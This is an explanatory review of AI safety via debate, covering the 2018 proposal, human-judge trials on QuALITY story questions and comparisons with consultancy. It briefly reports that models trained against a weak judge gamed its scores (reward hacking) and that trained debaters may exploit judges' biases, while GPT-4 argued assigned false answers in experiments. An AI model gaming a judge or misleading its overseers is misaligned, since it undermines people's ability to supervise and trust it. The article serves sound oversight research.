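# Human judges of AI debates: why some trials helped and others did not

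## How AI debate works and why people are asked to judge it

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose answers they cannot check themselves. Since 2022, several research groups have tested debate with human judges. The first trials found no benefit, but most of the later ones found some.

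The proposal addresses a problem with how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This works as long as people can recognise a good answer. Irving and colleagues sorted tasks by how well a person can supervise them. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can still judge the result. In the hardest tasks to supervise, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to find, as in a proof thousands of pages long.

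On tasks of that last sort, a supervisor ends up rewarding whatever looks right. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that RLHF would then train models to sound truthful without necessarily being truthful. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed something close to this on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to satisfy a weaker model acting as judge, and after a while the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for supervision methods that would still work when the system is more capable than its supervisor.

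### The 2018 proposal

In the game Irving and colleagues describe, two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A person then reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and the agents learn by playing against copies of themselves, as programs had already learned to play Go.

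"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a traveller who asks where to go on vacation. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The traveller had thought of neither point but can weigh both. The debate follows one line of argument instead of listing every consideration about the two places. If both agents are good at choosing their best arguments, the result is evidence about all the arguments they left out.

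Debate relies on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. If that is so, an agent that lies against a competent opponent will tend to lose, and training will favour honesty. They hoped for a stronger result, that both agents would tell the truth as convincingly as they could in every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every state in which neither agent could gain by changing its strategy alone. They presented the central claim as an empirical one, which might hold in some settings and fail in others.

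They were optimistic mainly because of an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. In the analogy, a fast but limited algorithm H, which returns yes or no, takes the place of the human judge. Alone, H can settle only the questions it can compute, H(q). If one agent can give it evidence x, it can settle any question of the form "there is an x for which H(q, x) returns yes." If an opponent can reply with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) returns yes." Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every." If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question and both agents play perfectly, H can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

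For example, a weak judge can settle a debate about how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. One agent states the total and how many of those primes lie in each half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and the opponent names that half. The first agent then splits that half in the same way, and the two continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. The judge can therefore reject a false total by doing some addition and checking one number.

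The theorem assumes a particular kind of judge, though, and people may not reason the way that judge does. Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear, since people tend to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. They also doubted whether a person could follow a long dispute in unfamiliar terms, even if each step was simple. Their one formal experiment could not settle these concerns because its judge was an image classifier, not a person. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing its pixels to the classifier, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one fixed in advance. With six pixels revealed, the classifier was 59.4% accurate when the pixels were random and 88.9% accurate when the debaters chose them.

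### A debate on a story question

Most early trials with human judges used questions about short stories. In an invented story of about five thousand words, for example, the captain of a survey ship refuses to let a returning crew member, Lind, come aboard. The question is why the captain refuses. Answer A is that the captain suspects an impostor, and answer B is that the captain fears an infection. Answer A is correct. Two debaters have read the story, and the experimenter assigns one answer to each. The judge has seen only the question and the two answers.

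In the first round, the debaters write at the same time, without seeing each other's text. The debater for A says that the figure at the airlock makes mistakes Lind would not make, and quotes the line "Lind signed the log with the wrong hand." The debater for B quotes the captain as saying "Nobody comes aboard until the fever has passed." Software checks both quotations against the story and marks them as genuine. So far B looks like the better answer, since the captain appears to have stated the reason.

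In the second round, the debater for A quotes the sentence that follows the captain's words: "That had been the Calder, nine years ago." The captain was remembering an order from another ship. The debater for B, writing at the same time, adds that the captain puts on a mask before going to the airlock. In the third round, the debater for A quotes a standing rule that everyone wears a mask there because the air is thin, and the debater for B can only repeat that the captain seems afraid. The judge picks A with 85% confidence.

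B's first quotation was accurate but misleading, and the judge could not have discovered that alone. The debater for A had the text and a reason to check it. If that debater had missed the sentence after the quotation, a careful judge might well have chosen B, so the verdict depended on the honest debater's skill as much as on the judge's.

In most trials the experimenter assigns the answers, which guarantees that one debater argues for something false, whereas in the 2018 proposal the agents choose their own answers and may even agree, so neither has to lie. Irving and colleagues recommended assigning answers in experiments because if the honest side can beat any liar, then honesty is the winning strategy, and an agent trained to win would become honest.

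### How the trials are built

Debate is meant for questions that nobody can answer independently, so researchers cannot tell whether a judge has answered them correctly. Trials therefore need substitute questions. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which called for experiments on human judges, set out the requirements for a useful substitute. The experimenter must know the true answer, and the false answer must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge must be able to check some facts. For example, a debate about how a coin landed is not useful if only the debaters saw it, because the judge cannot check what either of them says.

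Most trials meet these conditions through information asymmetry, in which the debaters have a text that the judge cannot read, or cannot read in full. Irving and colleagues had suggested this in 2018, when no AI system could reason better than a person on most subjects, so that debaters who knew more than the judge could stand in for debaters who reasoned better. Verified quotations from the text provide the checkable facts. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) note in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was right. However, lacking a text is different from facing a system that reasons better, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, expect the long-run gap between people and AI to include mathematics,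 logic and much else.

The story questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, built it to defeat skimming. They hired writers to read each text in full and compose ten questions with four options apiece, and paid bonuses for questions that proved hard. Each question then went through two checks:

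- **Speed check.** Five people read the question and options, searched the text for 40 seconds, and had 5 more seconds to answer.
- **Untimed check.** Three or five other people read the whole text, answered, said whether the question had a single clear answer, and named the most tempting wrong option.

Pang and colleagues kept a question if a majority of its untimed readers found it clear and a majority vote settled the answer. That left 6,737 questions, including a hard subset of 3,360 that most people got wrong in the speed check. When three new readers with no time limit voted on a sample of the hard questions, the majority was right 89.1% of the time, so most of these questions can be answered given enough time.

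Two research teams, Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues, narrowed the pool further. They used only hard questions about science fiction stories that every untimed reader had answered correctly. They also cut the four options to two: the correct answer and the wrong one that readers had most often named as tempting. A judge who guessed would therefore be right about 50% of the time. Trials usually report judge accuracy, the share of judgments that pick the correct answer.

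Many trials also ask judges how confident they are, which makes it possible to measure calibration, or how closely their confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated judge is right in about eighty of every hundred judgments made at 80% confidence. Calibration matters for supervision because a developer could set aside the doubtful verdicts and train only on the confident ones, provided the confident ones are more often correct.

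### What debate has to beat

Judges' accuracy in debates is hard to interpret alone, so trials compare it with their accuracy in two other conditions. In the first, called the naive baseline, the judge sees only the question and the two answers. Accuracy can differ from 50% here because the wording of the answers can hint at which is correct; people in the trial by Khan and colleagues reached 60%. In the second, called consultancy, one expert argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge can usually question the expert before choosing an answer. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the judge has one adviser who cannot be trusted and no opponent challenges that adviser.

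Whether debate appears to help judges can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose that judges in an imaginary trial are right 72% of the time from the question alone, 60% after consultancy and 70% after debate. Their accuracy after debate is 10 percentage points higher than after consultancy, but 2 points lower than from the question alone.

- Against consultancy, debate helped: accuracy is 10 points higher.
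- Against the naive baseline, debate hurt: accuracy is 2 points lower, and the judges would have done better to read nothing.

A 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues used language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but its results against the naive baseline were mixed when the judge and debaters had the same information. The researchers considered consultancy a weak comparison, because a judge who always believes the consultant will be right only half the time.

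On story questions, a judge who has not read the story starts near chance, so a few genuine quotations may raise accuracy even if no one argues about them. A consultant also supplies quotations, so comparing debate with consultancy is more informative than comparing it with the judge's unaided accuracy. But debate also shows the judge a case for both answers and each side's replies to the other, and either difference could explain a gain over consultancy.

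### Why the judges are people

The 2018 proposal has a person decide who wins because it aims to align AI systems with what people want. Human time is expensive, so the plan was to train models to predict human verdicts and have those models judge most debates. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter account for general readers, said that the judges should eventually be humans or models trained from a small number of human judgments. Whether people or models judge, the verdicts depend on the quality of human judgment.

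Much of the research instead uses off-the-shelf language models as judges because they are cheaper and faster. The human part of the study by Khan and colleagues took annotators over a thousand hours and yielded 6,476 judgments, including practice rounds. Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used no human judges, ran nine tasks and about five million model calls. But a model judge is a good substitute only if it responds to arguments as people do, and there is reason to doubt that. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate made human judges more accurate, but most model judges either did not improve or got worse.

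A debater trained to win will look for weaknesses in human judges. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting a judge's predictable errors rather than by being right. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* compared debate to an amplifier. It would help a judge who can follow an argument and drop a bias once somebody points it out to reach answers beyond their own ability, but if the judge clings to the bias, debaters would be rewarded for feeding it. On this view, debate works above some threshold of judging ability and backfires below it, and only experiments can show which side people are on.

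Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested one part of this. They had a language model write debates about detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches using a rhetorical trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Sometimes the altered side accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Across 369 participants, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The result shows that style can sway human judges. It is weaker evidence on whether lies are hard to refute, because the other side's speeches were left unchanged and so could not expose the trick. The study also used only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges.

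All of these experiments use debaters of fixed ability, but the proposal concerns systems that keep improving. The scaling claim is that judge accuracy under debate rises as the debaters become more capable. If this is false, debate could work well in a trial and fail with the stronger systems that people most need help supervising.

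## One-turn and two-turn debates on story questions (2022)

Researchers at New York University ran the first trials of debate on the QuALITY story questions in 2022. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to each question. Reading one argument for each side did not help judges who had no time to read the story. Six months later the same group added a round of counter-arguments and again found no benefit.

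Both trials mainly compared judging with the debaters' quotations alone to judging with the same quotations plus the debaters' arguments. The judges could also open the story for a limited time. The trials therefore tested what arguments add for a judge who already has the evidence, which is narrower than testing debate as a whole.

The debaters knew more than the judges because they had read the whole story, which takes about 20 minutes, while the judges had between 90 seconds and a few minutes to read. The debaters were people standing in for AI systems. In *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, a post about the one-turn trial, Bowman (2022), the head of the NYU group, explained that language models of the time handled long texts poorly, so skilled people with a good incentive would give a better idea of whether the approach was worth pursuing.

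### The one-turn trial

Parrish and colleagues advertised for writers on Upwork, a website for freelance work, and hired the best 14 of 112 applicants after a paid test. For each question, a writer argued for one assigned answer in at most 500 characters and chose one to three snippets of up to 250 characters from the story. When a judge chose the answer a writer had argued for, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

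One question asks what showed the humility of Si Pond, a space pilot who is retiring. The correct answer is that Pond did not expect people at a fashionable bar to treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer is his quaint behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch.

The writer for the correct answer says that Pond had dreamed of such a place while alone in his spacecraft, and was taken aback when a woman at the bar recognised him. The writer for the wrong answer says that Pond cared little for luxury or prestige, and quotes a line in which he would have preferred a more tangible reward than a watch. Both writers quote real lines, and both make Pond seem modest. But the second writer says almost nothing about how Pond behaved at the banquet, the subject of the wrong answer. An opponent could have pointed this out, but the one-turn format allowed no reply, so the judge had to notice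 it alone.

The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who had all scored at least 90% on a short reading test. A judge could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked. They then started a 90-second clock, which opened the story and whatever else the condition allowed. When the time ran out, the judge had 30 more seconds to choose. Each question paid 15 cents, plus 40 cents for a correct answer. There were three conditions:

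- **Passage only.** The judge could skim or search the story.
- **Passage and snippets.** The judge also saw the snippets that the two writers had chosen, and could click on one to jump to its place in the story.
- **Passage, snippets and arguments.** The judge saw all of this and the two written arguments.

Judges rotated through the conditions and never saw the same question twice. Three judges answered each question in each condition. About one task in ten was an attention check with an easy answer, and the median judge got 88.9% of these right, so most judges were making an effort.

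Judges were most accurate with the passage and snippets, and least accurate with the passage only. Parrish and colleagues did not publish an overall accuracy figure for each condition, but an appendix divides the results by how they chose the wrong answer. They picked wrong answers that fooled at least three of the five hurried readers in QuALITY's speed check, or that more than half of its untimed readers named as the most tempting. About half of the questions met both criteria.

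| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Passage only | Passage and snippets | Passage, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and untimed readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Untimed readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by 3.8 to 9.8 percentage points. Adding the arguments then lowered it by 1.6 to 4.6 points, which Parrish and colleagues describe as no clear effect. Accuracy was still well below the roughly 90% that Pang and colleagues had measured for untimed readers, so the arguments had room to help. The trial was also large enough to detect a substantial benefit, since the released data alone cover 1,472 questions and over 4,400 judgments in each condition.

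The snippets came from the contest too, though, because two writers with opposite aims had searched the story for the lines most likely to help them win. Even with the arguments added, judges did 1.0 to 5.2 points better than with the passage alone. So the opposing experts helped the judges by the evidence they selected, not by what they wrote about it.

### Why the arguments might have failed

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the two writers worked without seeing each other's case, so neither could expose the other's faults. Later researchers call this arrangement double consultancy. It leaves out rebuttal, which is supposed to make lying difficult in a debate. Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need several turns before it helped.

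Some judges also stopped trusting the arguments. Of the 91 workers who answered a follow-up survey, 51 said they had used the arguments, 21 had ignored them from the start or given up on them after finding them misleading, and 19 fitted neither group. Judges who ignore both arguments cannot benefit from the good one, though mistrust is reasonable because one of the two always supports a wrong answer. But mistrust does not explain the result, because workers who read the arguments were no more accurate than those who ignored them. Reading the snippets was associated with higher accuracy.

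Judges who did use the arguments may have been responding partly to their length. For every ten extra words in an argument, judges became about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer. Each extra snippet raised that likelihood by 4.2 points when judges saw arguments and by 2.8 points when they did not. Arguments for correct and incorrect answers were about equally long, so preferring longer arguments could not help judges find the correct answer.

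The time limit is another possible explanation, but Parrish and colleagues had some evidence against it. In an earlier pilot with different judges, they started with a limit of 60 seconds, then tried 90 and 120 after several judges complained that they had too little time to read the arguments. Accuracy barely changed, and it was slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90. Where extra time did help, it helped most in the passage-only condition, which had no arguments to read.

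Most judges in the main trial also answered before time ran out. The median time was 69 seconds with the passage only, 54 seconds with snippets, and 57 seconds with snippets and arguments. The arguments could add up to 1,000 characters, but the median rose by only three seconds, so judges must have skimmed them or spent less time on the story. Parrish and colleagues accepted that 120 seconds might still be too short and that workers might have rushed at every limit. The pay could have encouraged rushing, since workers who finished sooner could move on to the next paid question.

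### Adding counter-arguments

The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), was designed to address several of these problems. It kept the arguments from the one-turn trial and hired new writers to attack them. (The paper gives the number of writers as ten in one place and twelve in another.) Each new writer saw both arguments and answered one of them, adding more snippets if they wished. Writers defending the correct answer earned a bonus of 20 cents for each judge who chose it, while those defending the wrong answer earned 75 cents for each judge who did not choose the correct one.

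In one example, an alien ship has captured some people, and the question is what the ship's main concern is. The correct answer is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its master, and the wrong answer is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both original writers quote the same line, in which the ship says its masters will be displeased if the passengers are hurt. The writer defending the correct answer adds that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer infers that the masters must be bounty hunters, because they want their captives undamaged.

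In the second turn, the writer for the wrong answer calls the opponent's first argument deceptive and quotes a character who compares the passengers to rabbits in a snare, as evidence that the masters mean harm. The writer for the correct answer quotes the ship's statement that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers, which gives a judge a good reason to reject the answer about bounty hunters. But the judge also has to dismiss the false accusation of deception, and the writer for the correct answer has no third turn in which to respond to it.

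The researchers chose their judges more carefully this time. They hired 32 people through Upwork, favouring teachers, writers and lawyers, and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. They also used the pilot to set the time limit. Judges first decided from the arguments and snippets, with no time limit, then opened the story and judged again. Among the 16 judges they kept, three quarters of first judgments took 101 seconds or less, and three quarters of judgments with the story open took 195 seconds or less. Together that is almost five minutes, which became the limit for each judgment in the main trial.

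Judges made two judgments per question, one after the opening arguments and one after the counter-arguments. In the comparison condition, judges saw only the snippets at each stage. The researchers left out the passage-only condition because the one-turn trial had already shown that snippets help.

### Paying judges to abstain

Judges answered on a seven-point slider, with full confidence in one answer at each end and "abstain" in the middle. This let the researchers test whether arguments help people recognise when they do not know the answer, which matters if a wrong verdict is harmful. Two payment schemes determined how sure a judge should be before answering. The table gives the bonus, in cents, that Parrish and colleagues set for each response.

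| Response | Simple scheme | Abstention scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Right, fully confident | 60 | 45 |
| Right, moderately confident | 45 | 40 |
| Right, slightly confident | 30 | 35 |
| Abstained | 15 | 20 |
| Wrong, slightly confident | −5 | −17 |
| Wrong, moderately confident | −30 | −33 |
| Wrong, fully confident | −60 | −55 |

Suppose a judge is 65% sure of an answer. Under the simple scheme, the judge earns an average of about 18 cents for a slightly confident response (0.65 × 30 − 0.35 × 5), more than the 15 cents for abstaining. Under the abstention scheme, the same response earns about 17 cents, less than the 20 cents for abstaining. The researchers intended judges to answer when at least 60% sure under the simple scheme and at least 75% sure under the abstention scheme.

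The results were as follows. The last column leaves out abstentions, so it shows how often judges were right when they gave an answer.

| Scheme | Judgment | Arguments shown | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | First | No | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81.4% |
| Simple | First | Yes | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78.1% |
| Simple | Second | No | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
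| Simple | Second | Yes | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
| Abstention | First | No | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82.2% |
| Abstention | First | Yes | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82.0% |
| Abstention | Second | No | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
| Abstention | Second | Yes | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

Under the simple scheme, judges were slightly less accurate with arguments (72.8% correct on the first judgment and 72.2% on the second) than without them (74.8% on both). With arguments, they were also more often fully confident in a wrong answer. Judges who had read the arguments were no more accurate after reading the counter-arguments. None of these differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

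When abstaining paid more, the gap between judging with and without arguments almost disappeared among the questions that judges chose to answer. On the first judgment, judges with arguments gave fewer wrong answers than under the simple scheme (13.3%, down from 20.4%), but also fewer correct ones (60.6%, down from 72.8%). They had been unsure about many of the answers they got wrong under the simple scheme, and could now avoid those mistakes by abstaining, but the arguments did not help them find more correct answers.

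Under the abstention scheme, accuracy rose between the two judgments with or without arguments. It went from 63.3% to 66.7% for judges without arguments and from 60.6% to 64.7% for judges with them. The counter-arguments therefore cannot explain most of the gain. More time and the extra snippets are more likely causes, because both groups had them.

Parrish and colleagues suggested that arguments may do more harm when little is at stake than when a wrong answer is costly. The evidence for this is weak, because they found no significant interaction between arguments and payment and did not assign the two payment schemes at random. They introduced the abstention scheme partway through, after judges had been more confident than expected, and at the same time reminded them that abstaining was far better than answering wrongly. Some judges had said in a survey that they avoided abstaining because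 they did not like to seem indecisive. The new payments, the reminder and the judges' growing experience could each have changed how they answered.

### Were the arguments good enough?

The arguments may also have failed to help because they were poorly written. To check this, four of the researchers read four of the stories and rated every argument from 1 to 10, according to whether they could think of a better one. Parrish and colleagues report average scores of 7.5 for arguments supporting the correct answer and 7.2 for those supporting the wrong one. Counter-arguments averaged 7.9 for correct answers and 7.1 for wrong ones. About 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers, and 85% of those for wrong answers, clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack.

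The writers mostly did what the researchers asked, and the honest side's arguments were slightly better. But the raters had read the stories and knew what a good argument should contain, so their scores show that the writing was competent, not whether a judge in a hurry could tell which side was right.

The raters also noticed that some questions had one clearly true answer and one clearly false one, so the honest writer could point to the facts. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers could be partly right. The raters suspected that these questions made debate especially difficult because the honest writer had no plain falsehood to expose.

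Beth Barnes, who had run earlier debate experiments at OpenAI, described a related problem in a comment on Bowman's post. In Barnes's own trials on a short story, debaters' sense of what a passage implied often came from its style, its word choice and their expectations about such stories, and they could not turn these impressions into arguments that a judge could check. Barnes guessed, however, that the NYU debates had failed simply because they were too short.

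### How much the null results count against debate

The trials are good evidence that a short written case for each side, even with one reply, does little to help a hurried reader who already has the relevant quotations. They are much weaker evidence against debate in general. Bowman called the one-turn result a "very slight update" toward thinking that debate is difficult to use in practice.

These results call for caution, partly because neither trial included consultancy, so neither could show whether a judge is safer with two opposed experts than with one unreliable adviser. Judges who distrusted both arguments could also search the full story, while someone supervising an AI system on a question beyond their own ability would often have no such alternative. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, groups these trials with later ones in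 which the judge sees only short verified quotations and cannot search the full text.

The two-turn trial also had only 16 judges, so a difference of two or three points could easily be chance, and arguments could still help or harm slightly.

Using people as debaters also limits the conclusion. If capable writers could not help judges in this format, a language model that wrote no better would probably have failed too. But these writers were freelancers with writing experience, and most had not trained as debaters. A stronger debater might find the decisive line more often or explain more clearly why an opponent's quotation is misleading, but it might also build a more convincing case for the wrong answer. Neither trial varied the debaters' skill, so the trials provide no evidence on whether accuracy would rise or fall as debaters improve.

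Bowman was interested in whether every debate would at least end in either a correct verdict or a draw. But even when judges had good reason to abstain, they chose the wrong answer 13.3% of the time with arguments, almost as often as without them (13.7%).

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, replied to Bowman's post that debates with more turns could probably handle these questions, though they might have to become quite complicated. He wrote that if they could not, that would be a significant finding about debate or about human reasoning. After the two-turn trial, Bowman remained broadly optimistic about debate but no longer expected it to work on this task with so little time and discussion. In the group's next trial, by Michael and colleagues, the judge could question the debaters and decide how many rounds the debate lasted.

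## Longer debates between skilled human debaters (2023)

The NYU group's third trial was its first to find that debate helps human judges. Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, recruited experienced debaters, and let each debate run as long as the judge thought useful. Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of debates between people, compared with 74% of sessions with a single human consultant. When GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, argued in place of people, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

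### The people and the questions

Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on NYU's debate team, all with at least a year of competitive debating. Six belonged to the research team, and the last was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. The university paid judges by the hour regardless of their results, so the main incentive to do well was a place on a leaderboard. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about the project, Bowman (2023) said that the students came in for several hours a week over several months.

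The debates used hard QuALITY questions about science fiction stories. The team dropped any question that a reader could answer from a sentence or two, since a single quotation might have settled the debate. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, and judges saw only the passages that debaters quoted. Nobody judged two questions about the same story, because they would have learned some of the plot in the first session.

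### How a session worked

The judge began by reading the question and stating a probability for each answer. In 91% of debates these probabilities were between 45% and 55%, so judges could tell very little from the wording alone. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. From the second round they wrote in turn, so the later speaker could reply to the earlier one.

A speech could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations. Between rounds the judge could ask questions, request the text around a quotation, or tell a debater what still needed proving. The judge also updated the probabilities, which the debaters could see, and either continued the debate or ended it. The software released the two speeches in each round together, because debaters with the wrong answer often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed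 who they were.

Consultancy followed the same pattern, but with one expert. The expert had 1,500 characters per round, including 500 for quotations, so the judge could receive as much text and evidence as in a debate.

The team let the judge intervene because of problems in the pilot, where they had tried debates in which the judge stayed silent and the debaters continued until both agreed to stop. Debaters could not tell whether they had answered a point well enough, and judges had no way to clear up basic confusions. Honest debaters also tended to stop too early, because they knew the story and overestimated how convincing their case would be to someone who did not.

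### The scoring rule

The researchers wanted judges to report their real confidence and to stop once further rounds were no longer worth the time. They ranked judges by the average of this score:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is 0. A judge who gives each answer 50% and never continues scores −1.

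Suppose a judge has continued twice and is 90% sure of answer A. Stopping now scores log₂(0.9) − 0.10, or about −0.25, if A is correct, and log₂(0.1) − 0.10, or about −3.42, if A is wrong. If the judge is right 90% of the time at this confidence, the average score is 0.9 × (−0.25) + 0.1 × (−3.42), or about −0.57.

Exaggerating would lower the average score. If the same judge claimed to be 99% sure, a correct verdict would score −0.11 and a wrong one −6.74, for an average of about −0.78. The scoring rule is "strictly proper," meaning judges get the best average score only by reporting what they actually believe.

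Each additional round lowers the judge's score by 0.05. If another round justifiably raises the judge's confidence from 90% to 92%, the average score rises from −0.57 to about −0.55, so a gain of two percentage points outweighs the penalty. Without the penalty, a judge could keep the debate going until the debaters had quoted the entire story, and then read it.

Each debater's score was log₂ of the probability that the judge gave to their answer. Debaters were not penalized for length, because a penalty would have given those who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly.

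### Results in the four conditions

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions between February and August 2023, all with human judges. Lower calibration error is better. The quotation figures exclude repeated quotations.

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round (limit 500 characters) | Average judge score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
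| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

The ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy was statistically significant, though narrowly (p = 0.04). The two AI conditions did not differ significantly from each other or from either human condition.

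Even a perfect judge might not have reached 100%, because some questions were flawed. After each session the debaters, who had read the story, rated whether the official answer was correct. They called about 10% of the questions evenly disputable and thought the official answer was probably or definitely wrong in another 3%. The researchers used these ratings to estimate a ceiling of about 92.5%, and judges of human debates fell 8.5 points short of it.

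The trial did not include double consultancy, so it cannot show how much of the ten points came from the debaters' replies to each other and how much came from simply hearing both sides.

### One question in all four conditions

The team used one question in every condition. In "The Cool War," a Soviet spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cuban agents in Stockholm, and the question is why. The correct answer is that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong answer is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

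In the human debate, the debater for the wrong answer quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The debater for the correct answer quoted a report that the Cubans, now under arrest, said "a fat little Russian" had framed them. After one round, the judge gave the wrong answer a 70% chance of being right. The judge asked whether the "fat little Russian" was Pashkov, and the debater for the correct answer found a line in which Pashkov gives "short and fat" as a hospital gown size. When the judge asked how the framing worked, the same debater quoted a passage where Pashkov leaves an invoice taken from the Cubans in a stolen car. The judge stopped after three rounds, 99% sure of the correct answer.

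In the human consultancy, the consultant argued for the wrong answer and kept returning to the line about a disturbance. The judge was suspicious and asked what someone defending the other answer would cite. The consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest but called it a "tough sell," and left out the accusation of framing and the planted invoice. After eleven rounds the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, noting that the consultant might still be hiding evidence.

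The two GPT-4 debaters gave rival interpretations of the same quotations for seven rounds. The judge called the debate "circular" and picked the correct answer with only 65% confidence. In the AI consultancy, GPT-4 happened to defend the correct answer, and the judge accepted it with 99% confidence after three rounds.

The researchers chose this question because human debate succeeded on it and human consultancy failed, so it illustrates how an opponent can help but not how often that happens.

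### Why debate did not help when GPT-4 argued

GPT-4 debaters quoted less new evidence than human debaters and were worse at responding to their opponents. They quoted only 127 new characters per round, about a third as much as the humans, and 35% of the material they quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for humans. Judges rated how well debaters answered their opponents' arguments on a five-point scale, giving GPT-4 an average of 1.6 and humans 2.5. Debate gives a judge little more than consultancy does when debaters seldom expose each other's false claims.

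GPT-4 was also worse than people at defending wrong answers, which made consultancy with it safer. Judges were right in 60% of sessions where a human consultant was assigned the wrong answer. Since about half of the human consultants were given wrong answers, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant defended the correct answer. With GPT-4 the pattern reversed, and judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the correct one.

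Michael and colleagues suggest that judges who caught GPT-4 in a clumsy lie could be fairly sure that it had the wrong answer. When they caught no lie, they might still distrust it, even though it was telling the truth. Judges also learned to expose GPT-4 by asking for a summary of the whole story or asking about the other answer, which often led it to reveal the truth. Its training to be helpful and honest may explain this, in which case a model trained to win might be much harder to catch. The researchers also accept that better instructions might have made GPT-4 argue more effectively.

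The 40% figure surprised habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]*, a post sharing the study on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. A consultant who refused to answer any questions would seem to leave the judge guessing and so win half the time. Julian Michael, the study's first author, explained that judges could see which answer the consultant was defending, so one who refused to cooperate would look dishonest and the judge could choose the other answer.

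### Session length and calibration

Human debates were also quicker to judge than human consultancies. They were 68% as long and used 61% as much quoted evidence. Judges had seen an average of 3.5% of the story by the end of a debate and 5.8% by the end of a consultancy, so they were not simply reconstructing the plot from quotations.

Consultants quoted more per round than debaters did, yet their judges needed more rounds. Michael and colleagues think this is because judges have no reason to believe a consultant's unsupported claims. In a debate, a claim becomes more believable if an informed opponent could have disputed it but didn't.

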